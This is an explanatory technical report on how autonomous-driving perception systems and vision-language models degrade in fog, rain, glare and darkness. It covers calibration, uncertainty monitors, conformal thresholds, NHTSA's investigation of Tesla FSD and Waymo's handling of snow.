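| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 / 0.18% | 0.62 / 0.29% | 0.52 / 0.21% | 0.49 / 0.21% | 0.53 / 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 / 0.14% | 0.41 / 0.17% | 0.41 / 0.18% | 0.42 / 0.17% | 0.40 / 0.16% |

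VAD in rain is the clearest example of a small increase in path error accompanying a large drop in safety. Its path error grew by 9 cm, or 13 percent, while its collision rate more than doubled. A few centimetres of error matter much more beside a cyclist than on an empty road.

Under motion blur, UniAD's collision rate was 908 percent of its rate on clean input. The paper reports this figure for the models without language and attributes it to extreme weather, but UniAD's worst result in weather was 531 percent, in snow. Blur also increased UniAD's path error by 79 percent.

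The ratio is large partly because the starting rate was very low. On 5,689 frames, a rate of 0.13 percent is about 7 collisions and 1.18 percent is about 67. OpenEMMA's rate hardly changed, but even in clean conditions it was slightly higher than UniAD's rate in fog.

OpenEMMA's steadiness may come from data on the car's recent motion rather than from understanding the images. Besides one front-view image, it receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds, and the test degrades only the images and the lidar data. That history comes from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver was already braking for a pedestrian, a model can plan to slow down without detecting the pedestrian. In a closed loop, the history would come from the model's own driving, so it would no longer include a human driver's reactions.

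Liao and colleagues designed RoboDriveVLM, the model that performed best, and built their own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from the published descriptions. The full RoboDriveVLM uses radar, which the test apparently did not degrade, so its advantage over the camera-only models partly reflects the extra sensor. The comparison is reasonable evidence that blur and weather can raise collision rates much more than they raise path errors, but weaker evidence that language makes a driving system safer.

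### Answers about images that a model cannot read

Companies are starting to put vision-language models in cars. According to Xie and colleagues, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has put a model that combines vision, language and driving actions into customers' cars, and NVIDIA is bringing its Alpamayo model to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Some of these models can describe the scene or explain a decision. This could help a developer understand a failure, provided the explanation depends on what the camera recorded.

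*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about clean images and the same images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. The table shows results for 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA-mini, such as which objects are present and how many there are. The calibration gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

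| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, fog | Accuracy, glare | Calibration gap, clean | Calibration gap, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 40.6% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 35.2% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 37.7% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 |

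Glare cut Qwen's accuracy by almost a third, but its confidence apparently did not fall. If the whole gap between confidence and accuracy comes from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92 percent on clean images and 93 percent in glare. Mammen and colleagues also gave each answer an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. For LLaVA-OneVision, a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one 65 percent of the time on clean images and 52 percent in glare, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

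On DrivingVQA, which uses questions from French driving theory tests, the same corruptions changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models may cope well with bad images, or they may not need the images much, since knowing the traffic rules is enough to answer some theory questions. Guessing may also account for many of the correct answers, because the questions have two to four options and the models got only 45 to 56 percent right on clean images.

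DriveBench tests whether a model's answers depend on the image at all. It degrades camera images in 15 ways and asks about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. According to Xie and colleagues, it found that plausible answers can come from the wording of the question or from general knowledge, without reliable support in the image. Yan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.5 percent on DriveBench's behaviour questions whether the images were clean or darkened. Its perception score, however, fell from 42.8 to 36.2 percent, so darkening the images did remove information that the model could use.

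A fluent answer about an unreadable image is dangerous because it looks the same as an answer based on evidence. In the earlier example of dense fog, where one grey frame in fifty hides a pedestrian, a model that always answers "the road is clear" is right 98 percent of the time but misses every pedestrian. If a planner treats this guess as an observation, the car keeps its speed. A person who reads it may stop watching the road.

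A better answer would be that the camera cannot show whether anyone is there. Yan and colleagues built ObsDriveBench to test whether models recognise such limits, using real recordings from normal weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. They labelled each object as fully observable, partly observable or unobservable, separately for the camera, lidar and radar. The benchmark's questions cover what each sensor could observe, where the risks are, which paths are safe and what the car should do. The table gives the share of correct answers for four models.

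| Model | What each sensor can observe | Where the risk is | Whether a path is safe | Choosing a cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 53% | 54% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54% | 68% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12% | 57% | 42% | 100% |

The models nearly always recommend caution but are much worse at locating the danger. If almost all the correct actions are cautious, a model could get a near-perfect score in the last column by recommending caution every time. A car that did this would brake for fog but might not identify which lane to avoid.

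Seven of the 11 off-the-shelf models in Yan and colleagues' breakdown by weather judged observability better in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather. GPT-5, for example, scored 40 percent in normal weather and 54 percent in sleet. The breakdown therefore does not support their conclusion that most models do best in normal weather. The models seem to be poor at judging what a sensor can observe in any weather, so their low scores do not mainly measure the harm done by bad weather.

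The labels may also favour two of the models tested, because Qwen3-VL-32B helped draft them and Gemini-3.1-Pro refined them. People with or working towards doctorates checked the questions and corrected errors, which reduces the problem but may not remove a bias towards the way these models interpret a scene.

Choosing the right option is also much easier than driving, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. A car has to find the options itself, act within a fraction of a second and deal with the consequences. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, had a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive. In open-loop tests, SimLingo followed 83 percent of spoken-style instructions to change lanes, but it completed none of them when Xie and colleagues tested it in a closed loop. Weather played no part, and the roads had no other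 traffic. The closed-loop test was stricter because one failed manoeuvre made all later ones on the route count as failures, but that alone can't explain a success rate of zero.

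## Can the car tell that it cannot see?

A detector returns an empty list of objects when the road is empty, but it can also return one in dense fog while a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead. The planner should respond differently in these two cases, and it cannot distinguish them from the list alone.

When a car drives at full speed towards a pedestrian, its detector has missed the pedestrian and no other part of the system has registered that detection has become unreliable. If the system does register that unreliability, the car can at least slow down.

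Suppose a pedestrian is present in one frame out of 50, and the detector never reports a pedestrian who isn't there. If it misses 1 percent of pedestrians in clear air, the chance that someone is present when it reports no one is about 1 in 4,900. If it misses 90 percent in fog, that chance rises to 1 in 55, nearly 90 times as high. The car can calculate the correct probability only with information about how well the detector is currently working.

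A car can't tell that it cannot see by counting its mistakes, because, as Taylor and colleagues put it, "a miss leaves no trace at run time". Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that, when an image is badly degraded, a detector can return few or no boxes with high confidence that nothing is there.

### What a confidence score is worth

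The cheapest warning signal is the confidence that the detector already attaches to each box. It is useful only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct boxes:

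ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is the set of boxes in bin m, |B_m| is their number and N is the number of boxes in all bins.

The calculation below reuses the invented test with ten pedestrians and ten boxes from the earlier explanation of average precision. It uses only two bins, split at a confidence of 0.5.

| Bin | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
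|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.5 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15. Suppose low sun removes every box except the top four, which are all correct and have an average confidence of 0.89. The ECE improves to 0.11, although the car now misses six pedestrians instead of the four it missed at its threshold of 0.5. A pedestrian without a box belongs to no bin and so doesn't affect the ECE.

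Real detectors show the same effect. Mahin and colleagues calculated the ECE of detectors they trained on clear days and tested in real bad weather.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | mAP lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
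| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than by day, even though it found far fewer of the pedestrians at night. Its confidence scores were reliable for the boxes it drew but did not reflect the pedestrians it missed. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, confidence was already unreliable on clear days and was even less reliable in every other condition.

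A low ECE can also come mostly from boxes that no car would use. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, which gave 3.34 million boxes for 21,831 frames, or about 153 per frame. If nearly all of these boxes are wrong and have a confidence near zero, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is tiny, even if the few boxes a car would use are badly calibrated.

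Recalibration adjusts the scores afterwards, but the adjustment may not carry over to new weather. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real. On held-out BDD100K frames, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in the real fog of the DAWN dataset, 17 percent of the boxes it rated at about 9 percent were real, so the shift made its estimates too low. DAWN differs from BDD100K in more than weather, so fog may not be the only cause.

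*Cal-DETR* (2023) builds calibration into the detector's training and includes a test on 500 street scenes with severe simulated fog. Its measure, detection ECE, again covers only the boxes the detector returns. Vision-language models can also become less well calibrated in poor conditions. Glare widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in four of the five that Mammen and colleagues tested.

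### Ensembles and dropout

A single network can give a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar image because training barely constrained its output for such images. To make this visible, developers use an ensemble: they train several networks from different random starting points, run them all on the same image and average their answers. Suppose five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.56, and the wide spread indicates that the training data did not determine the answer for this image.

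Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. The software runs the network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and uses the variation between the results as a measure of uncertainty. This saves memory because the car stores only one network, but the software still has to run it many times per image.

*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) compared the two methods on small images cropped from driving recordings, each showing one road user, sign or traffic light. The ensemble had five networks, and the dropout version ran 20 times per image. The table shows the results for the most robust network in the study, with fog and rain added by image filters.

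| Pictures | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Light fog | 91.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Light rain | 85.0% | 88.1% | 85.4% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
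| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

The ensemble was the most accurate in every row, and its calibration held up best in heavy rain and heavy fog. Dropout was less accurate than the plain network in heavy weather.

More surprisingly, even the single network's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so average confidence in heavy rain was at most about 76 percent. A car could use such a drop as a warning. But every picture in this test contained an object, and the network only had to name it and place a box around it. On an open road, the network may miss an object entirely, and then there is no box whose confidence could drop.

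Confidence about a box's position was much less reliable. Diet and colleagues measured it with a related calibration error, which rose for dropout from 0.17 on ordinary pictures to 0.30 in heavy rain.

They also tried to save computing time by applying dropout only to selected layers, so that the rest of the network needs to run only once. The best layers depended on the task and the kind of shift. In classification, dropout helped just after feature extraction in rain, and near the output for unusual objects. A developer who uses this faster method therefore has to guess which conditions the car will meet.

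Neither method can recover information that never reached the sensor. Five networks that receive the same white frame may all predict that the road is probably empty, and their agreement then looks like certainty.

### Monitors that score the image

A monitor can judge the image itself instead of relying on bounding boxes. Many such monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how far an input lies from the training data. Becker and colleagues explain that this is the wrong measure for weather. Such a monitor may raise an alarm for a sharp picture of an unfamiliar street, even though the object detector works well there. It may also miss fog on a familiar street, because some models that estimate how probable an image is assign fairly high values to degraded pictures.

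Their own monitor learns what degradation looks like, regardless of the scene. It takes features from several layers of a detector and condenses them into a short vector z of length one. During training, the software degrades clean photographs with blur, noise, compression and similar faults. It pulls the vectors of two different scenes together if they have the same faults, and pushes vectors with different faults apart. The average vector of the clean photographs, μ, becomes the reference point, and each new image x gets the score

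S(x) = 1 − z(x)·μ.

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Developers use clean images to set τ for a chosen false-alarm rate, and may have to set it again for a different camera.

The table compares this monitor with some alternatives on everyday photographs that have a mixture of artificial corruptions. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

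| Monitor | Mildest corruption | Severest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the detector's top three boxes | 53% | 78% |
| Estimated probability of the detector's features | 50% | 74% |
| Deviation from the usual feature activations | 64% | 86% |
| Standard image-quality score (BRISQUE) | 75% | 83% |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from degraded | 85% | 90% |
| Becker and colleagues' monitor | 89% | 97% |

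A model's confidence is barely better than chance at detecting degraded images until the degradation is severe. At the mildest level, the plain classifier does nearly as well as the more elaborate monitor, which suggests that much of the gain comes from training on degraded images rather than from the monitor's design.

The averages hide weaknesses that matter on the road. On darkened images, the monitor did no better than chance at the first four of five severity levels, but scored 98 percent at the fifth. On simulated lens splashes, it scored 55 percent at the mildest level and 61 percent at the next. It handled motion blur well at every level of the main benchmark.

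The monitor did worse on real weather. On recordings from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, it scored 77 percent for dense fog, 79 percent for heavy rain and 69 percent for heavy snow. Adding simulated weather to its training raised these figures to 82, 87 and 72 percent. On another dataset it reached 97 percent for dense fog, but only 81 percent for light snow and 78 percent for light rain. The researchers removed doubtful cases, such as wet roads without visible rain, from some of the rainy sets by hand, but a car on the road would still encounter them.

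An alarm about the image also doesn't necessarily mean that the detector has failed. Across 24 kinds of degradation at five strengths, those that the monitor separated best from clean images also tended to reduce the detector's accuracy the most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. That correlation is across whole conditions, and Becker and colleagues state that the monitor's score does not predict whether the detector will fail on a single frame.

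### Measuring visibility and comparing sensors

To choose a safe speed, a planner needs a distance more than an alarm. The fog formula offers a way to estimate how far the camera can see. Suppose the camera records two dashes of the same lane marking, one 20 m ahead and one 50 m ahead. The near dash is 40 brightness levels brighter than the asphalt beside it and the far dash only 16. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially, so

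β = ln(40/16) / (50 − 20) ≈ 0.031 per metre,

and the visibility is 3/β, or about 98 m.

The method needs markings that are equally worn, evenly lit and not under snow. It also measures the fog rather than how well the detector performs in it. At 60 m only 16 percent of a pedestrian's contrast would remain, so the distance at which the detector reliably finds people could be well short of 98 m. Even recognising the type of weather from camera images alone is difficult. Taylor and colleagues tried this, and their estimators could not isolate fog.

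Another approach is to compare sensors. If the radar tracks something 60 m ahead in the lane and the camera reports nothing there, one of them is wrong. The disagreement does not show which sensor is right, because the radar may have picked up a ghost target or a metal cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian whose radar echo is too weak to stand out from the clutter, both sensors report an empty lane and the comparison does not reveal the failure.

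A car can check its lidar's range even with no other road users in view, because the road surface should return echoes out to a predictable distance. If the echoes stop short of that, at 25 m for example, something is limiting the sensor's range. It could be fog, but a wet road that reflects the pulses away from the car has the same effect.

Yan and colleagues asked vision-language models about disagreement between sensors. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 82 percent correctly when asked whether the sensors' observations of an object were consistent, but only 28 percent when asked which sensor observed it most reliably. GPT-5 scored 59 and 19 percent on the same questions. No off-the-shelf model scored above 44 percent on the second question. A car that detects a conflict has enough reason to slow down, but not enough information to decide whether to brake for the object.

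### Thresholds with a statistical bound

Developers can also accept that the detector gets worse in fog and choose its confidence threshold accordingly. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee. For each calibration image i, let L_i(τ) be the share of real objects that have no correct box with a confidence of at least τ, and let R(τ) be the average of L_i over the n calibration images for one kind of weather. The rule picks the highest threshold that satisfies

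n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the share of missed objects that the developer will tolerate.

The left side is what the average miss rate would be with one more image in which the detector misses everything. With 199 calibration images and a target of 10 percent, the condition is 0.995·R + 0.005 ≤ 0.1, so the measured miss rate must be at most about 9.5 percent. With 19 images, the limit would be 5.3 percent. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 10 percent, whatever the detector's design.

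The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new image is as likely as any other to have been one of the calibration images. Weather easily breaks this condition. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of objects in thin fog and 39 percent in dense fog, and four fifths of the foggy calibration images show thin fog while the rest show dense fog. The average miss rate is 9.4 percent, so the threshold passes. On a morning of uniformly dense fog, the detector misses 39 percent of objects with the same threshold. The guarantee can be extended to cover such shifts only by loosening the bound according to how much the distribution of new images differs from that of the calibration images, and nobody knows that difference in advance.

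The formula also treats the 199 images as independent samples, but if they are consecutive frames from one drive, they show only one foggy morning.

The bound is also an average over images. A frame with 19 detected cars and one missed child counts as a 5 percent loss, well within the target.

Taylor and colleagues tested the rule with a target miss rate of 20 percent. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather in DAWN, the detector missed between 18.8 and 19.4 percent of the objects in held-out images and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. With a single threshold for all weather, the miss rate in fog exceeded the target in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the data. False alarms were far more common at night on BDD100K, with up to 117 per picture. At 20 frames per second, that would be more than 2,300 false alarms a second.

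A target of 10 percent would have been impossible, because this detector produces no matching box at any threshold for more than 10 percent of the objects.

They therefore propose to set the price of a miss directly. If a missed object is λ times as costly as a false alarm, keeping a box that is real with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it costs λp. The software should keep the box when

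p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 10, the car keeps every box that has at least a 9.1 percent chance of being real. Measured by this weighted total of errors, separate thresholds for each kind of weather did about as well as a single threshold. The car can also estimate how many of the boxes it keeps are false by adding up 1 − p over them, where p is the probability that a box is real. It cannot estimate the number of missed pedestrians this way, because they have no boxes and therefore no probabilities to add.

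Using a different threshold for each type of weather also brings back the original problem, because the car has to know that it is in fog before it can apply the threshold for fog.

### How many warnings a driver will believe

Every monitor trades missed hazards against false warnings. Suppose fog makes detection unsafe in 1 percent of driving minutes, and a monitor gives a warning in 95 percent of those minutes but also in 5 percent of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 justified warnings and 495 false ones, so only 16 percent of its warnings are justified. In clear weather, the driver gets a false warning every 20 minutes on average.

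A driver who usually finds the road clear after a warning has good reason to check less carefully the next time. A stricter threshold might cut false warnings to 0.1 percent of clear minutes while catching 70 percent of unsafe ones. Then 88 percent of warnings would be justified, but 30 of every 100 unsafe minutes would pass without one.

These figures treat each minute as one decision. Monitoring single frames is harder, since a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame at 20 frames per second means one false alarm every five seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row filters out brief errors, but a white lorry that fills the view can trigger false alarms in many consecutive frames.

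### From the first fog to a safe speed

When fog sets in, the monitor has to detect the problem, the car has to warn the driver, and the driver has to look up, understand the situation and act before the car slows to a safe speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 90 m during a three-second takeover. Three seconds is an assumption, and a driver who has been reading a message may well need longer. Even with a hand on the wheel, the driver still has to find the hazard in the same fog that obscured the camera's view.

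The table adds one second for recognition, then braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² on a wet road. In the middle column, the car holds its speed until the driver reacts. In the right-hand column, it starts slowing at 2 m/s² when it issues the warning.

| Stage | Car holds its speed | Car slows during the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, 1 s | 30 m | 30 m |
| Warning and takeover, 3 s | 90 m | 81 m |
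| Braking to a stop | 113 m | 72 m |
| Total | 233 m | 183 m |

Either total is far more than a car can see in fog with 100 m visibility. A warning at the edge of a fog bank therefore helps only if the hazard is still far away. If the car slows down at once, it saves 50 m without requiring the driver to do anything. If the alarm is false, a slight loss of speed also disturbs the driver less than a chime would.

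Drivers using driver assistance are supposed to be watching the road already, so the car should not have to wait for them to take over, but they may be relying on it to warn them of trouble. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's degradation detection system either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact.

An automated driving system cannot rely on a human, so it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe stop. This saves the three seconds, so with hard braking the total falls to 143 m. But hard braking on a foggy motorway risks a collision from behind. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 m, and to reach the hard shoulder the car has to detect that the shoulder is empty, which its sensors may no longer be able to do.

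## What have crashes, investigations and deployments shown?

Most published weather tests use research detectors rather than the software in cars on sale. The fullest public evidence of how a commercial system behaves in poor visibility comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, has published its own account of how it handles bad weather.

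### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was active. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after four of these reports each described a Tesla that crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

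| | PE24031, at opening | EA26002, at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its view has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The filing counts one injury and one death, although the second column lists two injury incidents. NHTSA may have included the fatal crash among them. The 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed. In addition to the nine incidents, NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent ones that may be related.

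In 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether FSD copes with poor visibility. The suspected defect in 2026 is narrower, mainly whether the car detects the problem and alerts the driver in time. This may be easier to establish, because NHTSA doesn't first have to decide how far a camera should be able to see in fog. But a car could warn the driver promptly and still fail to detect a pedestrian, so a better warning would fix only part of the problem. NHTSA says it will also evaluate how FSD performs in degraded conditions.

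### What NHTSA found

Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, it developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras, and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

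Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the warning system therefore failed together, so the planner had no obstacle to brake for and the driver had no timely warning to take over.

Losing track of a vehicle after detecting it is a different failure from never detecting it. In uniform fog, a vehicle ahead becomes easier to see as the car approaches. If FSD lost track of one while approaching it, a likely explanation is that glare or a thicker patch of fog or dust obscured it. The published summaries do not include the frame-by-frame data needed to check this.

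These findings come only from crashes. When the system warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is usually no crash to report. The investigation therefore shows that FSD's degradation detection can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it fails.

On June 27, 2024, Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. It started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. (The crash's year and circumstances match the death of Johna Story in Arizona, though NHTSA does not name the victim.) Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert could "affect" a crash by reducing the impact speed without preventing it.

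When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the updated system. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### Why nine may be too low

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA opened an audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

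The count also depends on how NHTSA defines reduced visibility. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) limits the term to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may compensate for darkness, and exposure compensation may correct for light shining into the camera. A crash on an unlit road could therefore fall outside the investigation, even though the research detectors tested on real pictures lost the most accuracy at night.

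NHTSA also shortened the time window. Its 2024 request covered crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, while its 2026 request covers only the last 15 seconds. If FSD drives into a fog bank and the driver takes control 20 seconds before the crash begins, only the 2024 request would cover it.

### What a regulator asks

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several were for measurements that accuracy scores do not provide.

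| Subject | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Range | The greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Recognition | The time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it |
| Warning | The time from that recognition to an alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages |
| Vehicle response | Any slowing, braking or steering at or before disengagement |
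| Monitor accuracy | Correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the visibility monitor, and how much fog, glare and dust was in their data |
| False braking | Changes since April 2023 that reduced unneeded slowing in poor visibility, and any trade-offs |
| Drivers | The hand positions and activities Tesla considers acceptable, and its research on reaction times |

NHTSA could use the detection range and response times to calculate whether a crash was avoidable. The figures in this example are invented because Tesla's are not public. Suppose FSD detects a stopped car 70 m away in fog while travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a wet road. With a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 91 m to stop, so it is travelling too fast to avoid a collision by braking. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise the fog and another second to alert the driver,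 the car covers 75 m before the driver receives the alert.

If Tesla has never measured detection distance in fog, NHTSA wants comparable test data instead. If Tesla has none, it has to explain how much worse it expects the system to perform in fog than in clear conditions, and why.

The agency also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window will not notice the alert.

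The change may be justified if most of the red alerts were false, because drivers would have learned to ignore them and a quieter message might preserve their trust in the serious ones. NHTSA requested the measurements and studies behind the decision, including any on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. Until those are public, outsiders cannot tell whether most of the red alerts were false.

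The request about false braking involves a similar trade-off, because a car that slows down less often for harmless haze may also miss real fog more often. For each such change, NHTSA wants the counts of correct and incorrect detections and a description of any trade-offs.

In one request, NHTSA asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. Electrek concludes from the request that NHTSA is examining Tesla's decision to remove radar.

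The document is not public, and its contents cannot be determined from its title. An engineer might have written it to argue for keeping radar, or to describe a few cases in which radar helped. NHTSA's interest suggests that the document matters to the case, but not that it shows cameras are inadequate.

### Tesla's public position

Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) on its website as a system that "Drives for You". It adds in a smaller-print footnote that the driver must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA lists 15 examples of Tesla's public messages, including a post on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user on X wrote that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions".

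A system that keeps steering in a whiteout may still be unable to detect a stopped car in time. But a driver who reads that FSD works in all conditions has less reason to expect it to fail in fog. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla whether each example is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

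In another post on the list, Tesla says its global fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A large fleet does record more rare events than any one driver would see. But the agency describes the conditions in the crashes it reviewed as common, so too little experience with them is a poor explanation for those failures.

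Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company described it on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates its cameras' degradation in glare.

How it works is not clear from the name alone. If the name means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, the method could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. This would help against a veil of stray light, but less in dense fog or dust, and not where pixels have saturated. Eliminating glare problems entirely would therefore also require a sensor that doesn't saturate, or exposures short enough to prevent saturation.

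Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the technique in July 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company says the presentation includes data captured in low visibility and details of its testing, and asks the agency to keep the marked material secret. NHTSA has since requested the test results, the hardware and software versions that use it, and Tesla's assessment of whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

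Tesla had already asked for marked parts of its first response to be kept confidential permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), it argues that competitors could exploit the information and that "nefarious actors" could use it to damage the brand. Because of the request, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check the claims about glare. The request is not a sign that the results are bad, since Tesla says it regularly makes such requests.

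Tesla's answers to the July 2026 requests were originally due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. Answers about detection distance, time to alert and the change of warning colour were still due on August 12. No answer from Tesla or decision by NHTSA appears to be public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in October 2026, describes the engineering analysis as still under way.

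### Waymo and snow

Driverless cars have no supervising driver to warn, but their operator can decide when and where they run. In 2025 a Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the company's cars already encountered heavy rain, thick fog, bright sun and dust storms in the five cities they served. He said Waymo would pause operations in snowfall if conditions were beyond what its technology could handle. A Waymo product manager told a hearing in Boston that the company had not yet validated its system for fully driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground.

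Waymo says it prepares for winter by test driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. On closed courses, it puts the cars in extreme situations such as losing traction on ice. It also simulates rare events, such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and the car reduces its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. Each car also sends information about the conditions it detects to the rest of the fleet in its city.

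A car that detects a fog bank or an icy stretch could alert the rest of its fleet, so that the cars behind can slow down before they reach it. The first car would still have to detect the hazard unaided.

Waymo says it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. The snow miles are enough to gather training data from many kinds of snowy road, but too few to demonstrate a low crash rate. If a fleet drove 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 17,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about every 17 months at that rate. Evidence of safety in snow therefore has to come largely from closed-course tests and simulations, but Waymo's account does not include their results.

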